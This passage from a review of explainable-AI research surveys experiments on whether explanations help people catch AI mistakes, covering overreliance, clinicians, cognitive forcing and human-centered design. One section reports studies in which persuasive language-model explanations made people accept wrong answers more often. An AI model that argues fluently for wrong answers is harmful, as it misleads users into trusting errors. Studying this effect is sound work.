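| The answer and a statement that the model was 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heat map to the model's answer raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but anything that made them copy the model more often would have helped, because copying every answer would have scored 87%. People with the heat map followed the model 78.7% of the time. Combined with their accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 79% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

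Lai and Tan also highlighted random words instead of important ones. People still followed the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than when they saw only its answer. People were even more accurate when falsely told that the model was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy, apparently because they followed the model more. This effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

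Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight recent experiments on explanations, including this one, and concluded that the AI would have done better without the person in every case. Such experiments can show that explanations bring people closer to the AI's level, but not that they help people catch its mistakes.

### When the person and the AI are about equally good

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, chose a task with a smaller gap between people's accuracy and the AI's. People read eight facts about someone from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. They then saw information from the AI and chose between its prediction and their own. On average, people were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75%.

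In the first experiment, with 72 people, half saw how confident the AI was in each prediction. These people switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was high, as they should have, but their final decisions were no more accurate. A second experiment replaced the confidence scores with a bar chart of the Shapley values of the eight facts. The charts did not help people choose when to switch or improve their accuracy. But only nine people saw the charts, so a benefit could easily have gone undetected.

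Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, recruiting 1,626 people and placing about 100 in each version of the experiment. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilot tests, unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. To make the AI about as accurate as people, the researchers picked examples on which it scored 84%, 84% and 65%. People who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

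Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and most also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME or one of the researchers highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. No automatic method could explain the LSAT answers well, so a researcher wrote short arguments based on a preparation book. Some explanations gave reasons only for the AI's answer, and others also gave reasons for its second choice.

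When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI alone. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding LIME's highlights to the beer reviews gave 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the answer and confidence alone in any task.

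An explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to be right when the AI was right, but less likely to be right when it was wrong about a beer review or an LSAT question. These effects nearly cancelled out in the overall figures.

This result mattered because it was hard to blame on the experiment's design. The AI was no better than the person, so an explanation could not look useful merely by persuading people to follow the AI more often, as it could in Lai and Tan's task. The experiment also compared explanations with a confidence score, which most models can produce anyway. Explanations written by researchers raised accuracy no more than LIME's did, although people rated them as more useful. Unlike Suermondt and Cooper's anesthesia experiment, this one included bad advice, and in two of the three tasks explanations made people more likely to accept it.

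### Clinicians with wrong advice

Most people in these experiments were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Professionals might be harder to mislead. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested 220 clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists, in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). Each clinician chose drugs in 17 written cases, 12 of which included a recommendation from a simulated AI. Two thirds of the recommendations were right. Five experts had rated the drugs for each patient, and a choice scored 1 if the experts considered it among the best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

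The clinicians averaged 0.357 without the AI and 0.356 with it. The AI's own recommendations would have scored 0.667. This table shows the clinicians' scores with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A placebo, stating only that the AI used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
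| Experts' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices worse, and clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with the list of features. They did significantly worse than without the AI, but not significantly worse than with a wrong recommendation and no explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but only weak evidence that the feature list added to the harm. Many clinicians also ignored the AI. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

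*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used a larger experiment to test whether explanations could help clinicians recognize a biased model. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients who had trouble breathing, and asked them to judge how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Every clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

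About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in the older patients. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how each kind of help changed that figure, in percentage points.

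| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and this difference could have been chance. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, which is more than half of the original loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought these explanations were obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

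Explanations also added little when the AI was helpful. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

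Some medical studies report better results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one, but its experiment included only correct advice, so people who trusted the advice more were bound to do better.

### When an explanation makes checking easy

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, someone who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from an explanation that is also a passage of text. If this account is correct, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

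They tested it with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall somewhere. Across five experiments with 731 people, the researchers changed the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward:

- **Difficulty:** In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares it did, and people also found the right exit more often.
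- **Form:** When the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, left, up, right", people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.
- **Visible mistakes:** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward:** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

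In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easy to read and when the mazes were harder. Together, these results are strong evidence that overreliance is not inevitable. But a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. A heat map on an X-ray doesn't show whether the answer is right, because it can highlight the lungs even when the model is wrong about pneumonia.

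In less tidy tasks, examples and contrasts have sometimes done better than other explanations, as in the experiments on meals and exercise by Buçinca and colleagues. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment that tested counterfactuals, images altered so that the AI's answer would change, on 118 people who were not medical experts. The counterfactuals gave them better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than LIME and another highlighting method. These measures don't show whether people would have made better diagnoses.

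### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

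Who was better to begin with made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding the person cost 0.54. Here are some of the individual results that they and Bansal and colleagues report:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
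| Fake hotel reviews (another experiment) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Types of bird | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The same research team ran the fake-review task in the second row and the bird task, using the same procedure and an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They advise researchers to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

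That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The average combines highlighted words, feature scores and written arguments, so it could hide the benefit of a few useful kinds of explanation among many useless ones. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the analysis left much of this variation unexplained.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can argue fluently for an answer whether or not the answer is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tone of such arguments affects people's decisions. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predict whether people earned more than a certain income and whether students passed a course. Its predictions were right about 74% of the time for income and 68% for course results. It then explained them in a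 neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Each of their 320 participants judged 20 cases, seeing the predictions either alone or with an explanation in one of these styles. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but they did make people follow the predictions more, whether the predictions were right or wrong. An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive styles may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

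In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not easily check the answers. They showed high school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from R1, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the text R1 produced while working on the question, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The second column below is calculated from the published figures.

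| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it seems to have carried some useful information. The one-sided argument had a similar effect, although it led people to accept the most wrong answers. In the table, only the version with arguments for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, a difference of six points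 could well be chance.

In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues on general knowledge questions, explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on the wrong ones. People can check a source outside the model, and they can notice an inconsistency, which suggests a problem, without knowing the right answer. In these respects, both are closer to a highlighted path in a maze, which people can check for themselves, than to a well-written argument.

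### Why explanations often fail

Researchers have proposed four main causes. One is that people don't engage with explanations. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. In a sample of answers from people who had explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. The maze experiments also support this account, since people checked more when checking was easier or paid better.

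Another proposed cause is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The best evidence for this is the effect of random highlights in Lai and Tan's experiment. Other results count against it as a general rule. Jacobs and colleagues' placebo explanation had no clear effect on clinicians, and people solving mazes accepted no more wrong suggestions with written directions than with no explanation. Perhaps highlights look like analysis to people who don't know how to spot a fake review, while psychiatrists expect more than a mention of diagnosis codes.

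Explanations may also fail to reveal errors. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that when the AI's confidence was low, its bar chart would show no strong reasons and so warn people, but the charts did not have that effect. Even when an explanation does contain a warning, people have to know how to read it. In the husky experiment, highlighted snow alerted most of the graduate students, who had some training in machine learning. Jabbour's clinicians knew far more about X-rays than about how models go wrong, and highlighted bone did not clearly help them.

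Finally, people may not know enough to correct the AI's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Suppose the AI is right in 55 of 100 doubtful cases and a person would be right in 52. Even a perfect warning that these cases are doubtful would not help, because the person would get three fewer right by ignoring the AI. Similarly, when Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's second choice in doubtful cases, people agreed with the AI less but were no more accurate overall.

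Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they have the knowledge to judge its answers. In the book-review task, most people could correctly judge most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and an explanation of the AI's answer raised their accuracy on those reviews by 5%. In the other two tasks, explanations lowered people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes.

These causes can all operate at once, because correcting a mistake takes several steps. Suppose 60% of people examine the explanation of a wrong answer, half of those notice the problem, and 70% of those know a better answer. Only 21% will correct the mistake (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). Getting everyone to examine the explanation would raise this to only 35%. In the maze with the blue path, people could see the mistake at a glance. In the X-ray experiment, clinicians had the medical knowledge but seem to have failed at an earlier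 step.

### How far the results apply

Crowd workers have little at stake, but the clinicians' results were not much better, so the choice of participants cannot account for all the disappointing findings. Still, the clinicians judged written cases in an online survey, and no patient depended on their answers. Jacobs and colleagues also labeled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians could not learn how reliable the AI was. A doctor who used one system for a year might learn when to doubt it. Other experiments made learning easier than it usually is at work. Bansal, Zhang and Marusich and their colleagues all told people after each case whether they had been right, while a loan officer may wait years to find out.

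Small samples weaken particular claims, such as Zhang and colleagues' result on Shapley values or the perfect score with the blue path. They matter less for the general finding that explanations rarely produce large gains, because experiments with hundreds of people have found the same thing. Modest gains remain possible, given the wide margin of error in Jabbour's experiment.

Explanations that only make people agree with an AI more often look better than they are when the AI is more accurate than the people using it. Bansal's study, which matched the AI's accuracy to people's, is therefore more informative than Lai and Tan's. But many real systems do outperform their users. A bank or hospital with such a system might get more correct decisions by making people follow the AI more often, even if they became no better at spotting its mistakes. It would then depend on someone else to find those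 mistakes, for example by testing the model on different groups of patients before doctors use it.

Most of these experiments also measured little besides accuracy. In Bansal's study, 9% of the sampled participants who saw explanations reported that the highlights let them skim the text. An explanation that saves time without making decisions worse could be worth having, but an experiment would need to measure both time and decision quality.

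## What does human-centered explainable AI change?

In most of the decision experiments, researchers chose an explanation method first and then tested whether it helped. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) proposed instead that designers find out who needs an explanation, what that person has to do, and what kind of organization they work in before deciding what the system will show. For example, an engineer who builds a self-driving car and a passenger in it may need different explanations of what the car does.

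Part of human-centered explainable AI was familiar. Research on intelligible software had already sorted users' questions into types, and Miller had criticized researchers for designing explanations for themselves. Ehsan and Riedl paid more attention to the people around the user. They describe an engineer who rents computing capacity for a company's online services. Renting too little may crash the services, and renting too much wastes money. An AI system recommends an amount and supports it with data on past use. But the engineer answers to several other teams, and the data do not show whether those teams would back the decision. Ehsan and Riedl suggest testing whether signs of colleagues' approval would give the engineer more confidence than technical explanations alone.

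They also question whether explanations should always encourage people to accept advice. When software decides the order in which radiologists read scans, a bad ordering could delay care for an emergency patient. Explanations that prompt some skepticism might serve those radiologists better.

Ehsan and Riedl's earlier work shows a risk of designing around what people like. They recorded people explaining their moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They trained a neural network on these remarks to produce similar ones for a program that played the game. One version of the network received only the 7-by-7 grid of squares around the frog, which was all the program used. Another received the whole screen and gave more detailed explanations. People tended to prefer the detailed ones, although these could mention things the program had not used. Ehsan and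 Riedl accepted some loss of accuracy in return for quick explanations in plain English. The explanations were plausible but not necessarily faithful to how the program chose its moves, and asking users which they preferred did not reveal this.

### From a user's question to a method

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) looked for a practical way to start from users' needs. (This is Sarah Miller, not the Miller who reviewed the social sciences.) They wrote a list of questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 people at IBM, mostly designers, about what users of their AI products asked. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the list covered 124 of them. Another 22 made sense only for a particular product. The remaining 24 added new kinds of question, such as how the system changes over time. Liao and her colleagues published the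 extended list as a "question bank".

One interviewee worked on a tool that predicted which goods would sell. LIME could be used to explain why an item of clothing was predicted to sell badly, such as because it was boot cut, but the interviewee wanted to know whether a skinny cut would do better. That is a "what if" question rather than a "why" question, and it can be answered by changing the cut and running the model again.

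In 2021 Liao and other IBM colleagues turned this idea into a design process. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, describe four steps:

1. Ask users what they would want to know about the system, and why.
2. Group the questions and decide which matter most.
3. Work with engineers to find a method that can answer each important kind of question.
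4. Build a design, check it against what users said they needed, and improve it.

The researchers tried the process on a system that predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. The table shows four questions from one participant, with methods that the researchers' guide suggests for each kind.

| Question | Kind of question | Suggested answer |
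|---|---|---|
| Why this risk? | Why | A feature attribution from LIME or SHAP, or similar patients with the same prediction |
| Can I adjust this patient's care? | How to get a different prediction | A counterfactual explanation |
| What model or algorithm makes the predictions? | How the whole model works | The most important features overall, or a simple decision tree that imitates the model |
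| What conditions do the patients in the training data have? | Data | A document describing the data |

The last answer requires only good records, not an explanation algorithm. The second is riskier than it looks, because a counterfactual explanation shows what would change the model's prediction, while the doctor wants to know what would help the patient. For the pneumonia model that Lipton described, such an explanation could have correctly shown that asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk. Liao and colleagues call their guide a suggestion and advise designers to work out the details with engineers, who would need to catch mismatches like this one.

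In the IBM interviews, designers also ranked the questions they thought users cared about. They often put questions about why the system had made a particular prediction at the top, and questions about its accuracy near the bottom. "What if" questions ranked low too, although few products could answer them at the time. Designers of medical software said that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted, so even a good explanation could be unwelcome.

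### How data scientists read explanations

If researchers had been designing explanations for people like themselves, the explanations should at least have helped data scientists. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with two popular tools. One charted SHAP scores for a black-box model. The other displayed a generalized additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Its chart for age, for example, shows how much being 40 raises or lowers the prediction.

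The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they faced at work, then built six such problems into a task based on 1994 census data on income. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. Filling in missing values with the average is common, but here it made the model predict unusually high incomes for people aged exactly 38.

Eleven data scientists used one of the tools to explore the data and model. Ten doubted that a model of 1994 incomes would work well today, but only four noticed the problem with age. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one of the eleven noticed that the data used three names for the same kind of government job. On average, the participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6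 out of 7.

In a larger survey, 197 people with machine learning experience looked at charts from one of the tools. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

- People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less willing to put it into use. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready.
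- At most 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any type of chart meant, and about half did not understand them at all.
- People read the charts of the interpretable model more accurately than the SHAP charts, and found them less mentally demanding.

The third result gives some support to Rudin's case for interpretable models, although even their charts confused many people. Neither part of the study had a group without a tool, so the study could not show whether the tools made people's judgments worse.

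A later experiment included that comparison. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Some had only the usual programming tools, and others also had charts like those in the earlier study. People with the charts spent about a fifth as long on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think people settled for the first answer that looked good enough. Interactive tools, which let people change a case and see how the prediction changes, didn't solve the problem and took more mental effort. The experiment is strong evidence about understanding, but it did not test whether the practitioners would build worse models.

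### Showing what colleagues did

*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) argues that some of what a user needs to know is not in the model. It proposes "social transparency", which means showing who used the AI's advice before, what they did with it, when, and why.

They explored the idea through an imaginary sale. The participant plays a salesperson who has to offer a company called Scout Inc. a price for security software. An AI system recommends a price and shows the features behind it, such as the product's cost and the salesperson's quota. After the participant names a price, the screen shows how many colleagues received a recommendation and how many sold at the recommended price. It also shows records for three colleagues, listing their names and roles, whether they accepted the AI's price, whether they made the sale, and their reasons. The participant can then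 choose a new price.

The records can reveal facts the model lacks, such as a client's reduced budget or a pandemic's effect on what companies will pay. A SHAP chart could be perfectly faithful to the model and still leave these out. One participant, who directed a security center, said that doing nothing was sometimes safest "because you don't know what the machine doesn't know".

After seeing the colleagues' records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. This shows that the records influenced them, but not that the new prices were better. The sale was imaginary, so there was no outcome to check, and the researchers had written the records. Every participant saw the records, so there was no comparison group. Following colleagues is wise if they have information the model lacks, but it can spread one person's unnecessary discount through a whole team. Ehsan and his co-authors say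 they did not design the study to measure effects, and note that people can make mistakes by copying a majority or an authority.

Ehsan also describes a real case in *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts find unused openings in their firewalls. It was accurate and explained its advice, but the analysts hardly used it. Ehsan interviewed them and found that they objected to taking all the blame if the AI was wrong. When the company let them see how colleagues had handled similar advice, they used the system much more. The article gives no figures, and more use does not necessarily mean better security. Analysts who feel they share the blame may also accept wrong advice more readily.

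### Explanations that mislead by accident

A company can design an explanation to deceive people, but an honest designer can mislead them too. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use the title phrase to mean the unintended harmful effects of explanations.

Their example comes from an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots carrying food across a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in English, one described its actions in English without reasons, and one displayed only numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was. Nobody told the participants what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to.

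People with and without a background in AI both put too much faith in the numbers, for different reasons. Those with a background associated numbers with logical reasoning. They rated this robot the hardest to understand but also more intelligent, and many expected to be able to use the numbers later. Those without a background thought anything so hard to understand must be intelligent.

Experience with machine learning sometimes protects people from misplaced trust, but not reliably. In Kaur's 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy a flawed model. *Sensible AI* (2022) notes that a background in machine learning can create expectations that lead people to use explanations too much or too little. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns of misplaced distrust as well, because an unfaithful or overcomplicated explanation can make people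 reject advice that would have helped them.

Ehsan and Riedl suggest designing explanations that make people stop and think, for instance by asking them what would happen if the situation were different. They also suggest training designers and users to recognize pitfalls. They had not tested these remedies, and the poor results with interactive tools in 2024 are a reason for caution. But those tools let people explore "what if" questions, which is not quite the same as prompting them to answer one.

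### Objections and replies

Human-centered explainable AI has produced many frameworks but few tests of whether people make better decisions. Liao and colleagues presented the hospital project as an example of their process, and the social-transparency study did not measure outcomes. *Social Explainability of AI*, which builds on social transparency, studies how nontechnical explanations affect trust. But users' trust and their requests for explanations don't prove that decisions improve.

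Ehsan replies that the human-centered approach is "an ethos of design" and not a set of instructions. Ehsan and Riedl add that it would be irresponsible to test a system in a risky setting before understanding its users. These are good reasons to begin with interviews and games but not to stop there, because researchers can test human-centered ideas in ordinary experiments, as Buçinca and colleagues did with their explanations of exercise advice.

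Another objection is that the interview samples were small and narrow. Liao's 20 interviewees all worked for IBM and described users' needs secondhand. Only 8 of the 29 people in the sales study were salespeople, and 4 of the 9 clinicians in the hospital project came from the technology company. The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. A small sample is a serious problem for claims about which questions matter most, but less of a problem for discovering what kinds of questions exist, because one person can reveal a new kind.

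The findings may also be hard to apply elsewhere. If people's needs depend on their workplace, a study of IBM's products may be of little use to a bank. Liao and colleagues answer that designers should use their list of factors, such as how urgent a decision is, to decide what to investigate rather than to predict what they will find. Another organization can then reuse the process to discover its own users' questions. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the approach a lot of work, since each organization has to do its own research. Ehsan and Riedl admit that such work takes time, needs support at several levels of an organization, and requires researchers with deep knowledge of more than one field.

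### The agenda and language models

Ehsan, Riedl and others brought the agenda to workshops at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The 2021 workshop was on putting human-centered perspectives into practice, and the 2022 workshop was on going beyond "opening the black-box". *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) cites the papers for both. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) extends the challenge to the era of large language models.

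Language models seem well suited to this approach because users can ask whatever they want instead of choosing from a menu. Liao and colleagues had hoped for explanations that people could question this way. But in He and colleagues' loan experiment, talking freely with a language model did not protect people from wrong advice.

Researchers are also using language models to explain the charts that other explanation methods produce, which might reduce the confusion that Kaur and colleagues found. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies how such explanations affect people's perceived understanding and trust. Perceptions alone are not enough to judge whether the explanations work, since the data scientists in Kaur's study felt sure they understood the charts but missed more than half of the planted problems.

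## What should decision support offer besides reasons for a recommendation?

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* listed acceptance and persuasion among the reasons for a program to explain itself. Researchers now aim more often for appropriate reliance, which is harder to design for. Almost anything that makes people agree more often, even random highlighting, will raise acceptance. Appropriate reliance requires people to have, and use, information that helps them tell right advice from wrong.

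Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a problem with this aim. Suppose an AI predicts that two loan applicants with identical records will repay, and only one does. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the loan officer should have accepted the prediction for the applicant who repaid and rejected it for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. A design then has to help people judge, before the outcome is known, whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

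### Making people think first

Hospitals sometimes use checklists or a pause before a diagnosis to stop doctors from settling on their first idea. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with an AI:

- **On demand:** people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people decided first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
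- **Wait:** people waited 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavor and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. The table compares the forcing designs with two ordinary ones, which showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

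| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without an AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing, and this drop cancelled most of the gain from reduced overreliance. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the reduction in overreliance was small and could have been due to chance.

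People found the forcing designs more complex. On average, they also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but not significantly so. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, which is better evidence that they disliked the forcing designs.

Buçinca and her colleagues also measured "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among people who scored high and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop was not statistically significant. It was also the high scorers who significantly disliked the forcing designs. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard. But forcing made both groups much better at choosing the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26%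 for the others), so the difference between the groups may be smaller than that conclusion suggests.

### An explanation without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) went further and removed the recommendation. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. The explanation might be that avocados are a significant source of fat, and participants had to work out for themselves which meal contained more.

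Each fact about nutrition came up in three questions. People answered the first alone, had help with the second, and answered the third alone, which showed whether they had learned anything. The scores below are the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so someone who went from 50% correct to 75% would score 0.5. The figures in brackets are for questions without AI help, after which people found out only whether they had been right.

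| What the AI provided | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| The same, after people had given an answer | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three designs helped people at the time, but people learned only when they got an explanation without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina found the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants. Deciding before seeing the recommendation did not make people learn, even though it had reduced overreliance in the earlier study. Perhaps people who had already answered accepted or rejected the recommendation without studying the explanation.

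The three rows come from separate experiments with 221 to 268 people each, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments show that people processed the explanations, but not that they would have noticed a false one. The learning test came only minutes later. People who enjoy effortful thinking again benefited more.

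### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Bluster. Miller thinks that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's recommendation.

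His alternative, "evaluative AI", works more like Prudence. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it does not usually recommend one. The person chooses which options to examine, and the system presents evidence for and against each. Miller cites a 2003 study of doctors training in anesthesiology. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The doctors who did best committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

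One of Miller's examples is a program that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses. Here is how the same case might look with each kind of support:

| | Recommendation with reasons | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor sees first | Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer | Seven diagnoses, with three marked as likely: basal cell carcinoma, melanoma and actinic keratosis |
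| Evidence for basal cell carcinoma | The lesion is on the back, has a typical color, is scarred and sometimes bleeds | The same |
| Evidence against it | None shown | The lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed color |
| What a doctor who suspects melanoma can find out | Why the program prefers basal cell carcinoma | The evidence for and against melanoma |

Suppose the lesion is a melanoma, a more dangerous cancer. A doctor who gets the recommendation sees four good reasons for the wrong diagnosis. If the tool shows the evidence instead, a doctor who starts with the same wrong idea learns that the asymmetry and the change of color do not fit it. Both are warning signs of melanoma, so the doctor has a reason to consider melanoma next. This works only if the doctor opens the evidence and weighs it sensibly. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for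 images of skin lesions.

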